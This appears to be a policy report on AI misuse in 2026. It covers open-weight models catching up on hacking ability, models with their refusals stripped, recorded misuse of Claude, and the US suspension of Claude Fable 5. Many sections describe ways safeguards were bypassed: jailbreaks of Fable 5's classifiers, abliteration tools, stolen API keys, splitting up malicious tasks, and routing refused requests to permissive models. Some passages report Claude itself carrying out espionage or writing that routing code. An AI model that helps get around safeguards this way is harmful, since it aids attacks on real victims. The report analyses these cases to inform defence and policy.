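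Findings about cyber capability go out of date even faster than those about biology. UK AISI tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The length would grow nearly threefold in a year at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one. A reassuring test of a model from 2025 is therefore very weak evidence about one released now. GPT-6 Astra was a few months old when UK AISI published its result, and the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November.

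Both Astra models are hosted, but if open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, one with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability would appear in the first half of 2027. But UK AISI cautions that the lag it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in capability that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

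## Evidence from released models and recorded misuse

Researchers who measure uplift choose the model, the task and the safeguards, while attackers can use only what is available to them. By late 2026, attackers can download open-weight models that accept hacking tasks, but many still put great effort into using hosted models that sometimes refuse such tasks.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with the leading US models and with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. One test measured how far each model could get in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits. In the other, The Last Ones, models had to attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete it. The Decoder's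 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the US models' average score on the exploit test.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the exploit test | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Steps completed on the network, out of 32 | 11 on average | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks on the network | None reported | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

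The testers switched off the US companies' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Kimi K3 kept its own safeguards, but in practice they gave no protection against this kind of misuse, so nobody had to break or remove them.

One complete attack in ten attempts is a low rate, though with so few attempts the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But an attacker can try many targets. At a rate of 10%, an attacker who tried ten similar networks would have about a 65% chance of taking over at least one, if the attempts were independent. Real networks would usually be harder to take over. The simulated one was deliberately built with a way through and had nobody defending it, the model started with access to it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

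The American institute, CAISI (2026), had found much the same gap in GLM-5.2, whose safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of US models. GLM-5.2 appeared potentially harder to jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI had evaluated, but this resistance helps only when a company hosts the model for others.

### How much time the lag provides

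Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are still well behind the best closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains how UK AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, then looked for an earlier closed model with a similar success rate. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

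On The Last Ones, a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. UK AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model may also stall on a network because it cannot keep to a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed.

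Safeguards on hosted models can delay misuse by roughly the length of this lag. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, an attacker whom a hosted model refuses can use that one instead. The delay may be shorter if the attacker finds a jailbreak or an equally capable hosted model with poor safeguards. It may be longer for people without much money. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so they would need to rent servers or find a company that runs the model for its customers.

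An attacker who waits may also pay less. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro got much less far, but on short tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, it cost $0.28 a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Safeguards added little to these costs. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got past its refusals.

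UK AISI had been unsure whether open-weight models would match the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, has matched it, which would mean that open-weight models took about half a year to do so. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, on an index kept by Epoch AI. This lag is near the top of UK AISI's range, but the two groups used different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has started to widen.

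Developers of open-weight models can also catch up through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a covert distillation campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model that another company trains this way.

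Safeguards on a hosted model may still limit what another model learns from its answers through distillation. The US government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, and The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much weaker at exploits than at general tasks. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of hacking to learn from. If that is right, safeguards on hosted models lengthen the time before released models catch up, as well as limiting misuse during that time. However, Anthropic found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning seems to be enough. The explanation for Kimi K3's weakness is therefore plausible but unproven.

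### Models with their refusals removed

Some people alter restrictive models rather than wait for developers to release permissive ones. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest public library of open-weight models, listed more than 6,000 models whose refusals people had removed with one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) counted about 7,000 models on the site in November 2025 that people had fine-tuned to lack safeguards. The two counts cover different kinds of alteration, so the difference between them doesn't show a decline.

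Removing a model's safeguards used to require an expert. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop could now do it. Free software can do it in minutes. The developer of one such program says that people have made more than 3,500 altered models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. He also says he removed the safeguards from a new Google model within 90 minutes of its release. The downloads show that altered models are easy to find, but they are a poor measure of how many people use or misuse them, because one person may download many models and never misuse any.

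In a test reported by the Financial Times in May 2026, free software stripped the safeguards from open-weight models made by Meta and Google. Meta's Llama 3.3 then answered a question about the lethal dose of a poison. The answer shows that the refusals were gone, but it shows very little about how much the model would help someone cause harm, because toxicology references also contain such figures.

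The July 2026 pilot of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark covered more models and more kinds of request. Its researchers graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to questions about 26 kinds of terrorist misuse. They used no jailbreaks and gave each model one chance to answer. Two of the models were altered versions the researchers had downloaded from public sites.

| Result | Share |
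|---|---|
| Full refusals, all models | 57% |
| Answers that warned about the danger and then complied anyway, all models | 15% |
| Answers that gave real help beyond an ordinary search, all models | About a third |
| Requests that the two altered models complied with | 89% and 100% |

Somebody had removed almost all of the safeguards from the two altered models, and those in the other 25 often failed. They worked best on subjects that developers had presumably expected. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about planning an operation or avoiding detection. They also complied with 42% of requests when the user claimed to be a researcher and 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose, although the technical content was the same. A model cannot check such a claim, which is the problem Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

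Whether a model was open or closed did not determine how well it did with its original safeguards. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best. But anyone can turn Falcon3 into a model like the two altered ones.

The figures for the altered models measure how willing they are to comply, but their answers can still be wrong, and removing refusals sometimes damages a model's other abilities. Nobody has published a comparable result for an altered copy of Kimi K3. However, researchers have removed refusals from its predecessor, Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, so size alone seems unlikely to prevent the same change to K3.

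### Misuse recorded by a host

The fullest records of misuse come from companies that can read their users' requests. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, but those accounts had the highest average risk scores.

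The researchers gave each account a score from 0 to 100, based on who the attacker seemed to be, how much Claude contributed and how much damage resulted or could have. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for all the accounts Anthropic banned.

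One attacker received the maximum score of 100. This group had Claude carry out much of an espionage campaign autonomously and broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Anthropic disclosed the campaign in November 2025. The group used about as many techniques as many medium-risk attackers, but it had an advantage because it connected Claude to ordinary security tools, which let Claude move between stages of an attack without waiting for a person. Refusal training and classifiers did not prevent the break-ins, and Anthropic shut the operation down later.

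According to Anthropic, criminals and lone activists had also adopted the same way of working by September 2026. Its report covering December 2025 to August 2026 describes cases the company considers unusually notable, and they show several ways a safeguard can fall short.

| Case | What Claude's safeguards did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage against Ukrainian and European governments | Failed to prevent the intrusions | The group targeted more than 20 organisations and also stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
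| A lone activist attacking European political organisations | Failed; the activist used other customers' stolen access keys | The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Spyware aimed at people in Iran | Refused nine in ten openly malicious requests, but were less consistent when the user divided up the work | The user built and tested spyware; Anthropic saw no live attacks carried out with Claude |
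| Guided weapons in northern Yemen | Blocked many requests, but not all | The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| A network of fake dating apps | Did not stop the deception, which no single conversation revealed | AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks |

The espionage and activist cases are attacks on real victims of the kind that UK AISI measures on simulated networks. They also show a weakness in identity checks. The activist worked for a month using keys that belonged to legitimate customers, so the traffic looked like theirs. A stolen key would be even more useful under a system that gives trusted customers more freedom.

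The spyware and dating-app cases fit the theoretical argument that harmless parts can form a harmful whole. Anthropic could see the harm only after connecting many sessions or accounts, and by then the dating apps had reached thousands of people.

Banning the accounts did not always end the activity. The weapons group in Yemen kept the simulation software it had already built, which works without Claude. In May, Anthropic banned an operator for running a research platform from a region Anthropic does not serve, but the operator regained access within days.

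### Biology cases with unclear intent

That research platform belongs to a separate group of five biology cases. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, so these cases may not be misuse. They matter because the work could make dangerous pathogens or toxins easier to develop, and because the users hid their location or the work's purpose.

In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. The platform's operator had built a system that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. After the ban, the operator extended it to send biology requests to more permissive models in general. Claude wrote much of the code for this, which the operator had described as a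 fix for excessive refusals. The classifier worked as intended, but the scientists could still get an answer from another model.

In another case, a researcher spent several weeks planning work to adapt a highly lethal bird flu virus to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models blocked such requests, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. This is one of the clearest recorded examples of a safeguard reducing uplift, though it relies on the company's own estimate.

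The other three cases met little resistance. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on a group of viruses that includes smallpox. The application proposed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two researchers redesigned toxins largely unimpeded. Anthropic had built the classifier to stop novices making known biological weapons, not to cover new compounds, so no safeguard existed for work at this level. Anthropic concludes that classifiers alone cannot separate good from bad uses here and that only trusted users should have access to advanced biological abilities.

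Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the report involved Fable or Mythos models. These models have Anthropic's strictest safeguards, which may have kept attackers away. But the models were available for only part of the nine months, some of them to few customers, and the report would not include undetected misuse. The lack of other cases is encouraging, but it is not strong evidence that the safeguards worked.

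### Abuse images and misuse on private machines

The best-documented serious harm from open-weight models is their use to make child sexual abuse images. People have modified open-weight image models and shared them for harmful purposes. Casper describes open models as offenders' "tool of choice" for these images because they run on the offender's own device, where there are few opportunities to moderate their output. Offenders can also start with a model whose safeguards someone has already removed.

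Hosted systems do not prevent all such abuse either. NPR reports that people have used popular chatbots to make fake child abuse images despite the chatbots' safeguards.

Abuse images are also unusual in leaving evidence. Offenders share them, so police and child protection organisations can find the images without seeing the computer that made them. But someone who uses a private model to plan an attack or write a fraudulent message may leave nothing that identifies the model.

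The evidence for other misuse of altered models is mostly anecdotal. WYSU gives two examples. Someone in a chat room that supports the Islamic State group claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research a bomb attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, someone advised a user who wanted AI to make scam calls to try software that removes a model's refusals. Neither example shows that the model helped anyone commit a crime. Altered models also have legitimate users, such as security researchers and police officers who simulate attacks.

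The counter-terrorism organisation behind the benchmark also keeps a list of real plots and attacks in which people used AI. By July 2026, it contained more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and attacks that killed more than 70 people. The total does not show how many attacks would have failed without AI. The list also lags behind events, since a case may become public only when it reaches court.

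In January 2026, Vicens reported for Reuters, in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, that thousands of internet-visible servers were running open models outside the controls of the major AI platforms. Researchers found hundreds of these with their safeguards removed. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys had gathered the data over 293 days, according to Aaj TV's article of the same title. They warned that criminals could take over such servers for spam, phishing or disinformation. The data measure how exposed the servers are, not how many attacks criminals have carried out with them, and leave out machines that researchers cannot reach over the internet.

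### Why low counts prove little

Recorded cases depend on how often people misuse a model and how likely anyone is to notice:

recorded cases = actual cases × chance that someone detects and reports a case

In an invented example, hosts record 300 cases of misuse on their servers, and investigators find another 3 involving open-weight models on private machines. If hosts detect 30% of the misuse on their servers, the true number there is 1,000. If investigators find only one in 1,000 private cases, the true number for open-weight models is 3,000. Judging by the recorded cases, hosted models would seem to be the main problem, even though open-weight models accounted for three times as much misuse.

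Nobody knows the real detection rates for misuse of hosted and privately run models, but the difference is probably large. Anthropic could describe one Chinese military researcher's software for attacking air defences because the researcher had used Claude. The researcher also ran another model on a private network, and Anthropic knew about that model only because the software connected to it. If the researcher had used only the private model, Anthropic would have had no case to report.

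Victims are unlikely to fill this gap. Anthropic notes that the attacks in its report relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched software. An investigator who examined only the victim's network might see a fast but ordinary intrusion and be unable to tell whether a model had helped, or which one.

Hosts do not see everything on their own servers either, because some customers pay for services that keep no record of their requests. The biology platform used one of these services to hide what its users asked. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and a company that never investigates its users has none to report. A longer list of incidents may therefore reflect better monitoring rather than more misuse.

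The argument over GLM-5.3 shows that a lack of evidence is hard to interpret. In early autumn 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that warnings about open-weight models as capable as Mythos Preview had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month by then, with little public sign that much had changed. In late October, a wave of reports of critical software flaws became known as "Black October". Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it, and that "fine" may have been the wrong word for the upheaval ahead.

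Neither the quiet month nor the wave of reports in October is conclusive. A month is a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack and for the victim to discover and disclose it. The October reports concern flaws, many of which defenders may have found first, perhaps with closed models. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but an attacker would still have had to get victims to visit the site.

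The attackers in Anthropic's report stole access keys, opened false accounts and paid resellers to use Claude, despite its refusals and the risk of a ban. They would hardly have done this if a free model had served them equally well. Until August 2026, hosted models apparently still had advantages over open-weight models for many attackers, so safeguards on hosted models could make a real difference. It would also be wrong, then, to assume that a large amount of misuse must be hidden on private machines. However, this evidence mostly predates GLM-5.3, and attackers who have since moved to an open-weight model will no longer appear in a host's records.

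## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, partly because officials doubted the safeguards on one of them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of American export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. Both models were hosted, so Anthropic could switch them off, change the safeguards and switch them on again.

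| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department issues an export-control directive, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| June 26 | The department lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

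### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has its cyber safeguards lifted, and at launch it was open only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. Fable 5 was for everyone else. Its classifiers looked for distillation attempts and requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

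An attacker caught by the classifiers would therefore get only what Opus 4.8 already offered. According to Anthropic's system card, this is why Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5, without such safeguards, was far better than both at skills such as developing exploits.

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use** helps attackers much more than defenders. Examples are writing ransomware and sabotaging a power supply.
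- **High-risk dual use** includes developing exploits, which both professional testers and criminals do.
- **Low-risk dual use** mostly helps defenders, for example by finding flaws that other models can already find.
- **Benign use** includes debugging and installing security updates.

Anthropic wants the classifiers to stop all prohibited and high-risk requests. Because they make mistakes near the boundary, it also has them block many low-risk requests and some benign ones. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should then reach only fairly harmless material. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The company knowingly refuses some legitimate work as a result.

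Tests before the launch suggested that the safeguards were strong but imperfect. SC Media reports that an automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Opus 4.8, on mostly simple tasks. A public bounty programme with about 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks, but no universal jailbreak. UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. Anthropic said it probably could not prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch. It therefore began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests.

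### The directive

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 soon after its release. Its researchers got past the safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding. At least five other companies called officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

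The two sides disagree about what happened next, and *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

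Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Anthropic could vet the members of a small programme such as Glasswing, but not the general public at a few hours' notice.

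Officials had worries besides the bypass. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, write that the government had approved 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) gives the official reason for the directive in its title.

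This may explain why the directive also covered Mythos 5. Mythos 5 does not have Fable 5's cyber classifiers, so a way past them makes no difference to it. Its main protection is Anthropic's choice of customers, and the government seems to have doubted that choice as well as the classifiers. The government restored Mythos 5 first, but only for organisations on its own list. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

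### How serious the bypass was

Sacks said that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, and tested other models to support this view. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. The directive left all eight available, so it could not have kept this output from a foreign attacker.

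Anthropic had an interest in this result, but an outside expert agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the model had done the ordinary defensive work it was built for. The comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so the same technique might still have found flaws in other software that weaker models would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos-class models, and the directive contained no technical details that contradict this.

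Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. If exactly 99% of attempts failed and each was independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). But Anthropic can see repeated failures on its own servers and close the account. It also expects the few answers that get through to lack enough detail to help an attacker.

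The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so outsiders cannot weigh this drawback against the benefit. The benefit was probably small if weaker models already gave the same answers. In the system card for a later version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that it allows vulnerability discovery in source code, which suggests the company did not think a broad block on such work was worth keeping.

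According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive, so CAISI's view is evidence that the old safeguards had not broadly failed. However, this is Anthropic's summary of the tests, and it does not give the number of attempts or the success rate.

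### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle partly because companies and officials had no common measure of how bad a jailbreak is and did not agree on what counts as one. Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said the hacker had got past the model's own refusals but not its separate classifiers, and that the answers that actually came from Fable 5 contained only public information.

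Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with help from its Glasswing partners, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from 0, for findings that are merely informative, to 4, for critical ones. Each level is several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
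| Breadth | It works for one vulnerability | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works almost immediately |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is public or very easy to find |

The sum gives a minimum level. Assessors cannot lower it, but they can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick way to repair the weakness. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would get level 0 today because ordinary security scanners detect the flaw.

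If Anthropic's tests of the weaker models are right, the Amazon finding would also get level 0. Officials who disagreed could then have challenged the specific claim that other tools could do the same.

The scale has weaknesses as a basis for law. It measures capability gain against other available models, which makes sense for estimating how much harm one jailbreak adds, but it also means that each careless release makes the next failure look less serious. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open-weight models has the same problem. The scale also gives a low discoverability score to a technique that a trusted researcher keeps secret, although an attacker may find it independently. It covers only cyberattacks, not biological weapons.

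Anthropic also promised to cooperate more closely with the government. It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and provide staff to help officials test them. It will report significant jailbreaks quickly and share the repaired safeguards for testing. It will also contribute teams and computing power to joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

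Anthropic's promise to report jailbreaks addresses a gap in the state laws, which don't require developers to report a broken safeguard until serious harm follows. But the promise applies only to Anthropic, and no law makes the company keep it. Anthropic called for regulation that would apply such rules equally to all frontier developers.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that they usually concerned particular customers, but this one covered every foreign national. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*,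 the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses linked to a limited set of countries, including Russia and China.

Under the export rules, someone who releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The dispute is whether a person who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received any technology.

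Supporters of the directive can point out that export controls have long covered intangible technology. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless) presents the argument that frontier models are exactly what such rules are for. The government could also argue that distillation lets users extract some of a model's abilities through its answers, or that the answers themselves are controlled technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which might cover instructions for a cyberattack.

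Opponents reply that a user never sees the model's weights or code. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and that it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can, with much effort, work out the source code from it. Distillation is similar to that kind of reverse engineering. If an answer counted as technology, that would support controls on dangerous answers, but the directive covered both models in full.

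A bill in Congress also suggests a gap in the law. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks it did so because the controls had not traditionally covered foreign access to American online software. He still calls the government's authority plausible. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the government was on "very shaky legal ground". The opponents have the stronger argument under the existing rules, since the government's position requires a new meaning of "release".

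Legion LegalTech, an American company with Canadian software developers, sued the US government on June 23. It said it had instantly lost the latest tool central to its product development and could not make up the lost time (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). The department withdrew the controls a week later, which left the legal question open. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

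The uncertainty affects how much the government can rely on this power. Anthropic obeyed within hours, under threat of criminal and civil penalties. Another company might go to court and keep its model online if a judge suspended the order.

### Failure, overreaction or cooperation

Some facts support the view that the safeguards failed and legal intervention was necessary. Fable 5 did something its classifiers should have blocked, and the underlying model was better at hacking than any other. Officials could not know on the first day whether the problem extended beyond Amazon's examples. Loveless describes a quick suspension as the cautious choice, because the government can stop access first and settle the technical argument later. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the directive would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

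But the bypass gave access only to abilities that other models already provided. As far as anyone has reported, the safeguards on Fable 5's more dangerous abilities held. The government also reacted differently when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed more broadly. That model stayed available after UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for its cyber safeguards.

Officials explained the difference by saying that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. Demanding stronger safeguards for a more capable model is reasonable, but the danger of a particular bypass depends on which abilities it unlocks, rather than on the most the model could do without safeguards.

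Critics of the directive also objected to how the government chose its target. The R Street Institute argues that the directive amounted to the mandatory preclearance that the president's June 2 executive order had ruled out, applied without published criteria to a company the administration disliked. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied that the dispute and the directive were connected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called for a clear process set out in statute. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all new releases.

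The suspension also hurt defence, because organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software lost access to it. The British member of Parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. Nolan reports that politicians in several countries concluded that their countries should depend less on American models.

The case could also be seen as a success for safeguards and law together, because within three weeks the government stopped access, Anthropic repaired the weakness and both tested the result. Legal pressure may well have made this faster, but Anthropic could have trained the same classifier while Fable 5 stayed online, and it already had records that could help it look for people using the technique. The directive also set no standard for the repair, so the company had to negotiate what would satisfy the government.

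On the public evidence, the government overreacted to this bypass, though a similar suspension could be valuable if a jailbreak unlocked something much more dangerous. Classified information could change that judgement. Nolan mentions a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had used the bypass, but the report did not say what evidence they had.

Nobody can tell from this one case whether the suspension prevented an attack, because nobody knows what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed available. The case is also a poor guide to how other companies would behave. Anthropic is American, had been preparing to sell shares to the public, and had a strong reason to end the dispute quickly. A foreign developer could ignore an American directive more easily.

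### Why published weights cannot be repaired this way

Every step of the repair depended on Anthropic's control of the servers, which also meant that no customer could keep using the old version.

If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, a directive on June 12 could have stopped further downloads from American websites. But people who had downloaded it in the previous three days would have kept their copies, and Anthropic could not have made them install the new classifier.

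Export law would fit a model's weights better than it fits access to a hosted model. Rozenshtein calls the weights the clearest case because they are the actual technology. But the rules exempt software that is already widely available to the public, so a developer that publishes its weights might put them outside the controls, and they can't be recalled after that. A government that doubts the safeguards of an open-weight model would have to act before the release, when it has only test results to go on.

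## What proposed legal controls would add, and where they fall short

As of late 2026, no US statute clearly lets the government stop the release of an open-weight model whose safeguards it doubts. The table lists six kinds of proposal that would fill this gap or others.

| Proposal | Gap it would fill | Who would have to comply | Who would escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing, with power to block | A lawful way to stop a dangerous release | Large developers | Smaller developers, and foreign ones with no business in the country |
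| Release rules that tighten with capability | Open releases that nobody can reverse | Developers of the most capable open-weight models | People who alter a model after its release |
| Export controls | Some influence over foreign developers | Sellers of chips, holders of unreleased weights | Smugglers, developers who need fewer chips, attackers at home |
| Duties on platforms and cloud companies | Distribution of a dangerous model after its release | Model libraries, cloud and software companies | People who have a copy or use foreign services |
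| Identity checks | Telling authorised users from others | Companies that host high-risk models | Users of open-weight models, thieves of access keys |
| Liability | Making companies pay for harm | Anyone a court can reach who has money | Foreign, bankrupt and anonymous parties |

### Testing with the power to block

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations. The rules would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover rich companies with little revenue, which the American state laws can miss.

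These developers would test their models for risks from biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research. They would also hire an independent evaluator, who could use their most capable models, read their unredacted reports and publish any disagreement. A government agency could act if the testing or evaluation was missing or inadequate, or if it found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use, though that restriction would work only for a hosted model.

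Anthropic also lists ways to keep the agency from abusing its power. The agency might have to go to court, or hold all models of equal ability to the same standards. These rules would address several complaints about the order against Fable 5. Another option would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. This would prevent arbitrary decisions, but the agency could do nothing about a danger its own scientists had found if the company and its evaluator had both missed it.

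The proposal would require developers to report stolen weights and actual harm within 15 days, but, like the state laws, it would not require them to report a newly discovered universal jailbreak. Anthropic has itself promised to report significant jailbreaks, so it could easily have proposed the same duty for all developers.

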